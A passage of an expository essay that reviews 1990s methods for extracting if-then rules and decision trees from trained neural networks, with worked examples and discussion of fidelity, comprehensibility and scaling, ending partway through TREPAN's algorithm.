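# Rule extraction from trained neural networks in the 1990s, and whether circuit discovery repeats its scaling failure

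## What rule extraction is and how its results are judged

Rule extraction is the attempt to translate what a trained neural network computes into a symbolic description that a person can read, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. These weights rarely mean anything to a reader. Researchers worked on the problem from the late 1980s and devised many methods, but Craven and Shavlik conceded in *Rule Extraction* (1999) that the work had had less impact than it should have.

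Researchers now search large language models for circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal parts and connections that carry out one behaviour. Like the researchers who worked on rule extraction in the 1990s, they want descriptions that are short enough to read and match the model closely enough to trust. A common account holds that rule extraction failed because, as networks grew, its descriptions became too long to read and too inaccurate to trust. Testing that account, and whether it applies to circuits, requires knowing what the 1990s researchers counted as a good description and how they measured it.

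### Why people wanted rules

In the 1980s, the obvious comparison for a neural network was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules supplied by specialists. MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections, could use its rules to explain its behavior. When it asked for information, a user could type WHY, and the program showed the rule that used the information and the conclusion it was trying to reach with that rule.

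A trained neural network had no explicit rules that a person could read. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, described networks as black boxes that gave no explanation of how an input led to an output, and counted this among their main drawbacks in real applications. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

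Expert systems also had a weakness: getting the rules out of human experts was slow, for psychological as well as technical reasons. A network could learn from recorded cases instead. Gallant's "connectionist expert system" of 1988 combined the two ideas in medical diagnosis. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) treats it as the origin of the field. Its units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments. To justify a conclusion, the system listed the units that had contributed to it in decreasing order of weight, and stopped once the combined weight of the listed units exceeded that of all the others. The remaining units could not then overturn the conclusion, so the list became the "if" part of a rule. Baron relates that doctors judged the rules reasonable, but also that many rules were irrelevant, and that Gallant offered the system as a tool for the engineers who built expert systems, not as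 a replacement for them.

The 1995 survey gave further reasons for extracting rules, which Diederich, one of its authors, restated in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008). Rules might show an experienced user where a network would go wrong on new cases, or reveal a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. They might also help engineers check a network inside a safety-critical system. Diederich admits that extraction does not prove that a network meets a specification, but it gives engineers something to compare with the specification, which he rates as about halfway to verification.

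*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), a doctoral thesis and the fullest account of the field from inside it, reports that on some problems networks predicted better than programs that learn rules or trees directly from data. Rule extraction was an attempt to keep that advantage and still produce a model people could read.

### Five inputs, three rules

A network consists of units joined by weighted connections, and each unit holds a number, its activation. Input units hold the features of a case, which are input variables such as a patient's cholesterol level. Output units hold the answer. Any units in between are hidden units, arranged in one or more hidden layers. To compute the activation of a hidden or output unit, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the unit's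 threshold term. In the simplest networks, the activation is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Most networks of the period used a smooth version of this step, such as the logistic function, which converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

Craven explains extraction with a network that has no hidden units at all. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, each of them true (1) or false (0), and one output, y. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the threshold term is −9, so that y is 1 exactly when

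6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

Three rules describe this network:

- y, if x1 and x2 and x3
- y, if x1 and x2 and not x5
- y, if x1 and x3 and not x5

Each is a conjunctive rule, meaning it applies when all of its listed conditions hold. We can test the middle rule by fixing the inputs it mentions and setting the others to the values least favorable to it. We then repeat the test while dropping the rule's conditions one at a time.

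| Conditions kept | Worst case for the other inputs | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, not x5 | x3 false | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | x3 false, x5 true | 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3 | 0 |
| x1, not x5 | x2 and x3 false | 6 − 9 = −3 | 0 |
| x2, not x5 | x1 and x3 false | 4 − 9 = −5 | 0 |

When all three conditions hold, the total never falls below 1, because x4 has no weight and x3 can only add to the total, by at most 4. (The thesis gives that maximum as 6, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) The rule is therefore valid. It is also as general as a valid rule can be, because if any one condition is dropped, some input turns the output off.

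Together, the three rules cover every input that makes the total positive. The total can be positive only if x1 is true, because x2 and x3 contribute at most 8 and the threshold is 9. When x1 is true, the total is positive exactly when at least two of the conditions "x2", "x3" and "not x5" hold. Eight of the 32 possible inputs make the total positive.

That description is itself a shorter rule: y, if x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}. An m-of-n rule applies when at least m of its n listed conditions hold. Using one here shortens the list by only two lines, but a single 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 conjunctive rules.

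A decision tree lays out the same information as a sequence of tests. The reader starts at the top, follows the branch that fits the case at each test, and finds the answer at the end of the path. A tree for Craven's network needs six tests if each test can look at only one input, but only two if a test can be an m-of-n condition. The length of a description therefore depends on the language used as well as on the network, which matters when people use length to measure how hard a network is to understand.

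### Why most networks are harder to read

Craven's example is easy to read because it has only five weights and each has a fixed meaning. A positive weight always pushes the output towards 1, and a negative weight always pushes it away from 1. The typical network in 1996 had hundreds or thousands of weights, and Craven considered that number an obstacle in itself, even though a single weight is usually easy to interpret.

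Hidden units cause a bigger problem, because they can make the direction of an input's effect depend on other inputs. Suppose one hidden unit switches on for "x1 and not x2", another switches on for "x2 and not x1", and the output switches on if either of them does. Then x1 turns the output on when x2 is false and off when x2 is true. This kind of effect is called non-monotonic.

Hidden units are sometimes readable anyway. Baron describes a well-known network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on the relationships within two families, one English and one Italian. One hidden unit tracked nationality, another the generation, and another the branch of the family. But networks often learn a distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit serves many concepts. A rule that describes a single unit may then be correct without corresponding to any concept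 a doctor or an engineer would recognise. This difficulty led Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), to analyse the network as a whole instead of unit by unit.

### Looking inside the network, or only at its answers

Andrews and colleagues sorted the existing methods by how much of the network's interior each one uses. They named this property translucency, and their terms became standard.

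A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights, then combines them. Craven illustrates this with a network that has five inputs (x1 to x5), three hidden units (h1 to h3) and one output, y. The output is on if any hidden unit is on. Unit h1 is on if x1 and x2 are true, h2 if x2, x3 and x4 are true, and h3 if x5 is true. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule gives a rule in terms of the inputs alone: y is on if (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5.

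A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It feeds the network inputs, records the outputs, and learns rules directly from these pairs. Because it doesn't use the network's weights, the same procedure works on any classifier.

Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* outlines one called DEDEC, which uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance, then runs an ordinary rule-learning program on cases described by the important inputs. In 1998 the survey team and another colleague added a "compositional" class, mainly for methods that extract finite automata (machines that step between a limited number of states) from recurrent networks, which process sequences.

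Craven's division of the field does not match this one. His "local" methods are close to the decompositional ones. His "global" methods produce rules that state the output directly in terms of the inputs, regardless of what the method inspects, and several of them inspect the weights. One of Gallant's procedures tests a candidate rule by passing ranges of possible activations through the network layer by layer. Thrun's method passes ranges in both directions, using linear programming. A method by Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia reads the signs of the weights along every path from an input to an output. None of these treats the network as a black box, yet Zhou lists Thrun's among the pedagogical algorithms. This discrepancy matters for any claim about scale. If a method only collects the network's answers, a bigger network mainly makes each answer take longer to compute, whereas a method that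 passes ranges through the layers has to analyze every layer.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

The 1995 survey proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou writes two of them as formulas. Let N(x) be the network's answer to a test input x, R(x) the rules' answer, and h(x) the correct one. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

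accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)].

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules agree with the network, and accuracy is the share on which the rules are correct, regardless of the network's answer.

A high fidelity score can make a description look more accurate than it is. Without the last of the three rules for Craven's five-input network, the other two still agree with the network on 30 of the 32 inputs. Their fidelity is 94 per cent if all inputs are equally common, but they miss a quarter of the cases in which the network's output is 1. Fidelity also always depends on the inputs used to measure it. If x2 were true in every test case, the measured fidelity would be 100 per cent, because x2 is false in both missed cases.

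Fidelity and accuracy also conflict wherever the network is wrong, because rules must either copy its mistake or depart from it. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network. Zhou concludes that the field had confused two projects. Researchers who use the network only as a step towards a good, readable classifier should care about accuracy and ignore fidelity. Those who want to know how the network works should do the reverse, and should be concerned if the rules outperform it. The distinction seems right, and it means that many of the period's successes, in which compact rules predicted as well as the network or better, are weak evidence that anyone had understood the network.

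Extracted rules are consistent if the sets produced from different training sessions classify unseen examples in the same way. This is a lenient test, since two sets of rules can give the same classification for every example but use quite different conditions.

Comprehensibility was the purpose of rule extraction, but it had the crudest measure, the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Experience with expert systems had already given reason to doubt that explicit rules are always easy to understand. Diederich observes that a trace of rules from a badly organised rule base, with perhaps hundreds of conditions per rule, explains very little even though every step is explicit. Short rules can be opaque too. Diederich extracted rules from a support vector machine, another kind of classifier that is hard to interpret, which sorted news articles by topic. One rule assigned an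 article to "other topic" if eleven word stems, among them "oil", "jordan", "long" and "hous", each stayed below some numerical limit. These conditions have no connection that a person could grasp or remember. Diederich also doubts that the smallest set of rules is always the best explanation, because the best explanation depends on what the user wants to find out.

Craven adds two criteria, generality and scalability, to fidelity and comprehensibility. A general method requires no special training and no particular network design. Several methods of the time were not general because they altered training to push the weights into rule-like patterns. Craven objects that this avoids the problem, because a network trained under such constraints may well generalise differently from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network was the better predictor, it remains unexplained.

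One aspect of scalability is how the computation needed for extraction grows with the number of inputs, units and weights. A conjunctive rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n true-or-false inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules. That is 243 rules for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. A method that searched them all would soon become too slow to use as inputs were added, even if the rules it found were short.

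The other is how the size of the description grows. Craven observes that rules written unit by unit tend to multiply with the size of the network, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated. For example, if ten copies replace one hidden unit, each with a tenth of the original's outgoing weight, the network gives the same answers, but the unit-by-unit description has ten identical rules instead of one and a longer rule for the output. The method causes this growth, but Craven allows that some growth would occur with any method, because a hard problem may have no set of rules that is both simple and close to the network. For such cases he wanted a method that would let users decide how much fidelity to give up for a shorter description, and he found none among those he reviewed.

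## Methods that read rules from the weights, unit by unit

A decompositional method treats each hidden and output unit as a small network and extracts rules from it, as in Craven's five-input example. Hidden units complicate this because their activations can be any number between 0 and 1, while the conditions in an if-then rule must be either true or false. Most of these methods therefore treat every unit as either on (activation 1) or off (activation 0).

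Each connection into a unit then contributes either its full weight or nothing. The method finds a unit's rules by searching for sets of conditions that keep the unit's total input above zero whatever the other inputs are. It does this for every hidden and output unit, then substitutes the hidden units' rules into the output units' rules.

### Searching for combinations that switch a unit on

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, presented a search of this kind called KT and tried it on detecting wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, with infrared sensors. KT produces confirming rules, which give conditions for a unit to be on, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions for it to be off.

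The weights make much of the search unnecessary. Craven's five-input network had weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold term of −9. The sign of a weight fixes the direction of its effect, so a search for confirming rules can consider "x1" and "not x5" and ignore their opposites, "not x1" and "x5". The total is −13 in the worst case, when x1, x2 and x3 are false and x5 is true, so the conditions of a confirming rule must together add more than 13.

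The sizes of the weights then rule out many candidates. The largest contribution is 6, from x1, and that is not enough to turn y on, so no single condition is. The best pair adds 10, which is also too little. Three conditions add 14, which is enough, if they are x1 and two of "x2", "x3" and "not x5". This gives the same three rules already described for this network. Every other combination either contains one of those three or adds at most 12, so the search can stop. A disconfirming rule is even quicker to find, since "not x1" alone keeps y off.

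A unit with dozens of inputs can still have far too many combinations to examine, so KT also limits the number of conditions in a rule. With a low limit, the search can miss many rules. If the limit were two, it would find no confirming rule for this network. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, calculated that for one of their two DNA analysis problems, the lowest safe limit could require considering more than 100,000 combinations.

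Their own version of the search, SUBSET, instead limits the number of rules it collects for each unit. Its output suggested a better method. In one example, SUBSET finds four rules for a unit A: "B and C and D", "B and C and not E", "B and D and not E", and "C and D and not E". Together, these are equivalent to a single rule, that A is on if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold, but a reader of the list could easily miss this.

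### Grouping the weights

Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, looks for such statements directly. It rests on the idea that conditions with similar weights are interchangeable, so that only the number of them that hold matters. It has six steps:

1. Cluster. Start with each connection into a unit as a group of its own, merge the two groups with the closest average weights, and repeat until no two groups are closer than 0.25.
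2. Average. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Eliminate. Discard any group that cannot affect whether the unit is on. Then run the training examples through the network with one group silenced at a time, and discard any group whose silence never changes the unit's state.
4. Optimize. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the threshold terms, because the earlier steps may have changed when each unit switches on.
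5. Extract. Write one rule per unit, which compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Simplify. Where possible, replace the weighted count with m-of-n rules.

Craven illustrates the method with a unit that has five inputs and a threshold term of −4.5. Suppose that training has left weights of 7.0 and 7.2 on x1 and x2, and of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 on x3, x4 and x5. Clustering and averaging turn these into the weights in his example, 7.1, 7.1, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. Both groups matter, so neither is discarded, and the example needs no retraining. The fifth step then gives a single rule: y is on if

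7.1 × (number true of x1, x2) + 2.5 × (number true of x3, x4, x5) > 4.5.

One true input from the first group is enough, since 7.1 exceeds 4.5. If both inputs in that group are false, one true input from the other group gives only 2.5, but two give 5.0. The rule therefore simplifies to two:

- y, if at least 1 of {x1, x2}
- y, if at least 2 of {x3, x4, x5}

Conjunctive rules would need five lines to state the same thing.

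The elimination step matters more in a unit with many weak connections. Towell and Shavlik give an example with three connections of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. The four weak connections can contribute at most 4.4. If the total has to exceed 11, two strong connections are enough (12.2), and one strong connection falls short even with all four weak ones (10.5). The weak connections therefore never change the result, and the unit's rule is "at least 2 of 3".

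Because MofN handles groups instead of single connections, its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of connections per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. MofN's last step removes the weights from a rule by rewriting it as simpler rules, but if that would take more than five, it leaves the weighted count as it is. Towell and Shavlik print the rules from a network that recognised promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. Five of the eight rules for its two main intermediate concepts still contain weighted counts.

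The method also needs a network whose weights fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik built theirs from existing, imperfect rules with a program called KBANN. It creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules, adds strong connections for the conditions, and adds weak connections elsewhere so that training can bring in new conditions. The strong weights start near 4 or −4 and the others near 0, and they mostly stay in these groups during training. Ordinary training doesn't group the weights, and Towell reported in 1991 that MofN did not produce small sets of accurate rules from ordinary networks.

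Craven tried to extend MofN to ordinary networks by making training itself form the groups. He used soft weight-sharing, a technique that Nowlan and Hinton had devised to improve prediction. Training normally minimizes the network's error E on the examples. With soft weight-sharing it minimizes

λE − Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ),

where wᵢ is a weight, pⱼ is a bell curve (a Gaussian), πⱼ is that curve's share of the mixture, and λ sets the balance between error and simplicity. The second term is low when the weights lie close to the centres of the curves. Each curve therefore pulls nearby weights towards its centre, and training adjusts the curves' centres, widths and shares along with the weights. Nowlan and Hinton used one set of curves for the whole network. MofN needs groups within each unit, so Craven gave every hidden and output unit five curves of its own. In his experiments the technique made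 some rules shorter, though it mattered less than he had expected.

### Matching weights to templates

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, objected that a weighted count is not fully symbolic and can be hard to reason about. They preferred to find the m-of-n rule closest to what a unit does, even if the match is imperfect. Their method builds on earlier work by McMillan and compares the unit's weights with templates, each the pattern of weights that a particular rule would produce.

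The pattern is simplest when inputs take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The template for "at least m of these n conditions" has a weight of p for each listed condition (−p if the condition is negated), 0 for every other input, and a threshold term of (1 + n − 2m)p. If k of the n conditions hold, the total is

kp − (n − k)p + (1 + n − 2m)p = (2(k − m) + 1)p,

which is positive exactly when k is at least m.

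Alexander proved that, for given values of m and n, the only template that needs checking is the one that uses the unit's n largest weights by absolute value. This leaves at most 30 templates for a unit with ten inputs, out of 393,660 possible expressions. For each template, the method sets p to the value that brings the template closest to the actual weights. It then picks the template with the smallest squared distance from those weights.

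For a unit with weights of 5.1, −4.8, 5.3 and 0.2 and a threshold term of 0.1, the closest template is "at least 2 of {x1, not x2, x3}". The template's threshold term is (1 + 3 − 4)p = 0, and the best p is the average size of the three large weights, about 5.07. The squared distance between the unit and the template is about 0.2 per cent of the squared length of the weight vector, so the rule fits the unit very well.

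A single m-of-n template cannot express the function in Craven's MofN example, which combines "1 of {x1, x2}" with "2 of {x3, x4, x5}". Alexander and Mozer therefore added "augmented" templates, which can express it by joining an m-of-n expression to further alternatives or requirements. For promoter recognition, their method produced one rule, which requires at least 5 of 13 listed DNA letters to be in place. The rule predicted less accurately than Towell and Shavlik's longer set of rules, but a biologist could read it at a glance.

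The method can be used on networks that were not built from existing rules, but it requires inputs coded as −1 and 1, a matching activation function, and hidden units that are nearly always fully on or fully off. For some problems, Alexander and Mozer made the hidden units behave this way by penalizing intermediate activations during training. For a breast cancer problem, they also restricted the hidden units to positive weights.

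### Pruning the network first

Another way to get short rules is to prune the network before extracting them. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, reported rules comparable to those from decision trees in accuracy, number and average number of conditions. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, described the pruning in detail. One example codes nine facts about a person, such as salary and age, as 86 true-or-false inputs. With four hidden units and two outputs, the network has more than 350 connections before pruning, too many to yield concise rules.

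Training adds a penalty to the network's error:

ε₁ Σ βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ Σ w².

The fraction is close to 1 for any large weight, so the first sum roughly counts the weights that are not near zero, and it pushes small weights to zero. The second sum stops large weights from growing. Higher values of ε₁ and ε₂ let the method remove more connections later but reduce accuracy.

The pruning rule is based on a bound on how much removing a connection can change the network's output. Suppose a connection of weight w links an input to a hidden unit, and a connection of weight v links that unit to an output. Removing the first connection changes the hidden unit's total by at most |w|, and its activation by no more than that. The output's total then changes by at most |vw|, and the output itself by at most a quarter of that, because the slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4. If training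 has brought every output within η₁ of its target, and |vw| is no more than 4η₂ for every output, the error after the removal is at most η₁ + η₂. If this sum is below 0.5, the answer does not change. When no connection passes the test, the algorithm removes the one with the smallest product anyway. It retrains the network after each round and stops when accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

Setiono and Liu also dropped the requirement that hidden units be either on or off. Their method groups each hidden unit's activations on the training examples into a few levels. It then writes rules for the output in terms of these levels, writes rules for each level in terms of the inputs, and combines the two sets.

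Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear* applies a version of this method to a network that diagnoses heart disease. Pruning leaves two hidden units and ten connections. The first hidden unit has one input, the patient's sex, and needs two levels. The second combines seven inputs and needs three levels, which the method separates at 0.05 and 0.47. Patients at the top level get a negative diagnosis and those at the bottom a positive one. At the middle level, women get a negative diagnosis and men a positive one. A single on/off threshold for the second unit could not reproduce this, because the diagnosis changes at 0.05 for women and at 0.47 for men.

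The result is only two rules and a default, but most of the difficulty remains in the rules' conditions. Each condition compares a weighted sum of seven inputs with a limit, much as the hidden unit did. When a hidden unit has too many inputs for short rules, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trains a new subnetwork to reproduce the unit's levels, prunes it, and repeats until every hidden unit has only a few inputs. The final rules then describe a series of subnetworks trained to imitate the original unit.

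### When units are not switches

Towell and Shavlik did not think the on/off assumption was very restrictive, because a slightly modified activation function makes a unit behave almost like a switch. Craven replied that hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate activations. Suppose two hidden units each have an activation of 0.6 and a weight of 4 to an output unit whose threshold term is −6. The total is 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, so the output is off. A decompositional method treats both hidden units as fully on, gets 8 − 6 = 2, and predicts that the output is on. Rules that correctly describe when each hidden unit is above 0.5 can therefore still give the wrong answer when combined.

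Output units can break the assumption too. A network with several classes usually predicts the class with the highest output, even if the outputs are only 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If these units are treated as switches, all three are off and no rule applies. If two outputs are at 0.9 and 0.8, two rules apply at once. Craven had to put his extracted rules in order and add a default class to get a single prediction in such cases.

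Templates can reveal the problem because, as Alexander and Mozer note, a small value of p means that the unit works in the middle of its range, where its activation changes gradually. Setiono and Liu's levels can fix it, but only in small networks. Their heart disease network has six combinations of levels, but ten hidden units with three levels each would allow 59,049, so the approach depends on pruning away most of the hidden units first.

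### When a unit means nothing by itself

Towell and Shavlik also assumed that training does not change what a unit stands for. One of their extracted rules is "Promoter, if Minus10 and Minus35". The original rules also required a suitable twist in the DNA, but training removed that requirement. The extracted rule makes sense to a biologist because Minus10 and Minus35 are the original rules' names for the places where the protein RNA polymerase binds to the DNA. If training had turned Minus10 into a detector of something else, the rule would still carry the old name and would mislead readers.

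Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that the units' meanings were usually stable. They expected problems when the original rules lack a concept that the task needs, because training then changes an existing unit to represent it.

An ordinary network has no named units to preserve, and its representation is often distributed. Adding levels makes the rules for each unit more exact but doesn't solve this problem. If one unit in the promoter network stood for half of Minus10 and a third of Minus35, a rule that correctly described when it switches on would not correspond to anything in biology.

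Distributed representations also help explain why unit-by-unit descriptions grow with the network even when the function does not. Craven notes that trained networks often use many hidden units to represent a smaller set of useful concepts. The surplus units are rarely exact copies, unlike the ten identical units in the earlier example. Each has slightly different weights and therefore slightly different rules, so a program cannot shorten the description just by deleting repeated lines. Combining the hidden-unit rules with the output rules can multiply them further. If an output rule requires three hidden units to be on, and each of these has four conjunctive rules, substituting them into the output rule produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations.

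In principle, a program could simplify the joined rules until they were no more complex than the function itself. To do so, it would have to analyze the whole function from inputs to outputs, which reading one unit at a time was meant to avoid. Craven says that the descriptions local methods produce generally tend to grow with network size, but he doesn't claim to have proved this.

### Changing the training to suit the rules

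One defence of these methods is that researchers can train networks to satisfy their assumptions. Fu used steep activation functions, which produce intermediate outputs for only a narrow range of inputs. Ishikawa, whose work is summarised in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, added a penalty proportional to the smaller of h and 1 − h for each hidden activation h. The penalty is zero when h is 0 or 1 and greatest when h is 0.5.

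A method by Blasig, which Craven describes, pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every threshold term towards an odd multiple of 3. With true-or-false inputs, a unit's total is then always at least 3 away from zero, so its activation is above 0.95 or below 0.05, and each unit translates directly into one rule. Tresp and Hollatz instead used hidden units that respond only to one region of the input space, and each of these can be written as a conjunctive rule without any search.

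This approach continued after the 1990s. In *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, Huynh added a term to training that pushes the hidden layer's activation patterns further apart. The method extracted fewer rules from four public data sets, with no loss of accuracy.

Craven objected that special training has "really dodged the issue" when an ordinary network suits the problem best. The same objection applies to pruning and to his own use of soft weight-sharing. Lu and colleagues retrain their network after each round of pruning, so even a perfect description of the final network may not describe the original.

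How much this matters depends on which of Zhou's two projects the rules serve. If the goal is a readable classifier, the constrained network is a good solution whenever it predicts as well as the ordinary one, and Huynh's results suggest that it sometimes does. Towell and Shavlik even found cases where the extracted rules predicted better than the network, probably because simplification had removed details that fitted only the training examples. But someone who has to explain a network already in use cannot replace it with another. That network may also be large. Craven cites work by Opitz in which very large, complex networks predicted best, and unit-by-unit descriptions are longest for such networks.

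## Methods that learn rules by questioning the network

Rules for hidden units are only a step towards what most users want. A doctor who wants to know when a network will diagnose heart disease needs rules that link a patient's measurements directly to the diagnosis. A method can look for such rules without describing any hidden unit, either by proposing a rule and testing it on the whole network or by collecting the network's outputs for many inputs and learning a description from them.

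### Proposing a rule and testing it

Saito and Nakano (1988) proposed and tested rules in a system for medical diagnosis. As Craven describes it, their program works through conjunctive rules from the shortest to the longest. A network with n true-or-false inputs has

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · 2ⁱ

possible rules with at most k conditions. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n, and 2ⁱ counts the ways to require each of them to be true or false. For twenty inputs, this gives 9,921 rules with at most three conditions, but about 320 million with at most ten. Saito and Nakano therefore limited the number of positive and negated conditions in a rule, and skipped any combination of conditions that did not occur in the training examples.

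Their test runs the network twice. The first run turns on only the inputs that the rule requires to be true. The second run also turns on the inputs that the rule requires to be false. The program accepts the rule if the network gives the predicted answer the first time and a different answer the second time. For the rule "y, if x1 and x2 and not x5" and the five-input network described earlier, the totals are 1 and −3, so the rule passes.

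However, two runs cannot show how the network behaves on every input that satisfies a rule. Suppose the correct rule is "y, if x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4", but the program allows only two negated conditions. It may accept "y, if x1 and not x2 and not x3", because x4 is off in both runs. This rule is too general, and the output does not indicate the error.

### Passing intervals through the network

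A safer test considers every value that the unmentioned inputs could take. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, used this idea to draw conclusions from incomplete information. In his example, a system chooses the conclusion with the highest total from G1, G2 and G3. Inputs are 1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. Only the input V2 is known so far, and the totals are 1, −3 and 4.

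G3 leads G2 by 7. The unknown input V1 has a weight of 2 for G2 and 3 for G3, and V3 has a weight of −5 for G2 and −4 for G3, so together they can change this lead by at most 1 + 1 = 2. The system can rule out G2 without further questions. It can't yet decide between G1 and G3, because V3 has a weight of 5 for G1 and −4 for G3. It asks the user about V3, and concludes G1 if V3 is true and G3 if it is false. Gallant found it "amusing" that his system justified its conclusions with if-then rules although its knowledge base contained none.

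Gallant later extended the idea to networks with hidden units. To test a rule, his method fixes the inputs in the rule's conditions and lets the others take any possible value. It calculates the lowest and highest possible activation of each hidden unit, then uses these intervals to calculate the range of each output. If even the least favourable output agrees with the rule, the rule is valid. The method never accepts an invalid rule, because the intervals contain every activation that can occur.

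They can also contain combinations of activations that cannot occur, and this makes the method reject some valid rules. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, all using the logistic function, with these totals:

- h1: 10·x1 + 10·x2 − 15
- h2: 10·x1 − 10·x2 − 5
- y: 10·h1 + 10·h2 − 5

When x1 is true, the totals of h1 and h2 are 10·x2 − 5 and 5 − 10·x2. Each is the negative of the other, so the two activations always add up to 1 and the total for y is always 5. The rule "y, if x1" is therefore valid. But if x2 is unknown, each hidden activation can be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.993. The interval method combines the two lowest values, gets a total of about −4.9 for y, and rejects the rule. However, h1 is lowest when x2 is false and h2 is lowest when x2 is true, so they cannot both be at their lowest at once. The method accepts only the narrower rules "x1 and x2" and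 "x1 and not x2", and a reader has to notice that x2 makes no difference.

### Proof by contradiction

Thrun's validity interval analysis narrows the intervals by working backward as well as forward. It tests a rule by assuming that some input satisfies the conditions but gets a different answer, then checking for a contradiction.

In the example, suppose x1 is true and y is off. Then 10·h1 + 10·h2 is at most 5, so h1 and h2 add up to at most 0.5. Both are always positive, so each is below 0.5. But h1 is below 0.5 only if x2 is below 0.5, and h2 is below 0.5 only if x2 is above 0.5. No input meets both requirements, which proves the rule "y, if x1".

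For larger networks, the method uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The logistic function is not linear, but it always rises, so the method can convert limits on a unit's activation into limits on its total. For each layer of weights, it then calculates the tightest limits on the units above from those below, and on the units below from those above, repeating this through all the layers. The intervals never widen, so the process converges. If the method finds an inconsistency, the rule holds for every input that meets its conditions; otherwise, the rule may or may not be valid.

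The test still misses some valid rules. The method treats each layer of weights separately and passes on only an interval for each unit, which loses information about which activations can occur together. Thrun suggested using non-linear optimization to consider several layers at once, but warned that efficient techniques of that kind might produce inaccurate rules.

He described two ways to generate candidate rules. One starts from a single training example, which is trivially a valid rule for itself, and widens the permitted range of each input as long as the test succeeds. The other starts with claims such as "everything is in class C" and splits any it can't prove into claims about smaller regions.

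Thrun tried the widening method on a network with five hidden units that modelled the position of a robot arm. The rules had to distinguish safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. Under one rule, which covered 17.1 per cent of all configurations, the arm was safe if the second joint was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees. On average, the first ten rules covered 30.2 per cent of configurations, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 per cent, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4 per cent.

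Each of these rules was exact, but there were far too many to read. A rule describes a box, with a range for every joint angle, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so only small boxes fit near it. The network itself was tiny, so the length of the description came from the shape of the function and the form of the rules. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and remarked that "neural networks are their own best description".

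He nevertheless proposed the method for deep networks, where the errors of approximate methods can accumulate from layer to layer. Exact rules avoid that problem, but the method loses information at each layer, so more layers should make general rules harder to confirm.

Thrun's validity interval analysis is hard to classify as decompositional or pedagogical because those categories combine what a method inspects with what its rules describe. The method inspects every weight, but its rules describe only how inputs relate to outputs. Zhou's label "pedagogical" therefore fits the rules but doesn't reflect the computation that repeated linear programming requires.

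### How TREPAN builds a tree

A method that only collects the network's outputs avoids this analysis. Craven and Shavlik presented one, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN describes a network with a decision tree, and it queries the network only for the class of one complete input at a time. Their earlier method had to determine whether all inputs in a region belong to one class, which is as hard as testing a rule if the network has hidden units.

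The network serves as an oracle, a source that can label any input on request. Its answers are correct by definition, because the tree has to describe the network and not the outside world. Craven's thesis gives the fullest version of the algorithm:

1. Relabel. Run the training examples through the network and replace their original classes with its answers.
2. Model the inputs. Estimate from the training examples how often each value of each feature occurs.
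3. Gather cases. Start with a tree that is a single leaf. If too few training examples reach a leaf, generate artificial inputs that would reach it and ask the network for their classes.
4. Label the leaf with the most common class among its cases. If they almost certainly all belong to that class, close the leaf.
5. Choose the open leaf where expansion could remove the most disagreement with the network.
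6. Find the test that best separates that leaf's cases by class, create a new leaf for each outcome, and return to step 3.
7. Stop when the tree reaches a size limit or no open leaves remain, then remove redundant tests.

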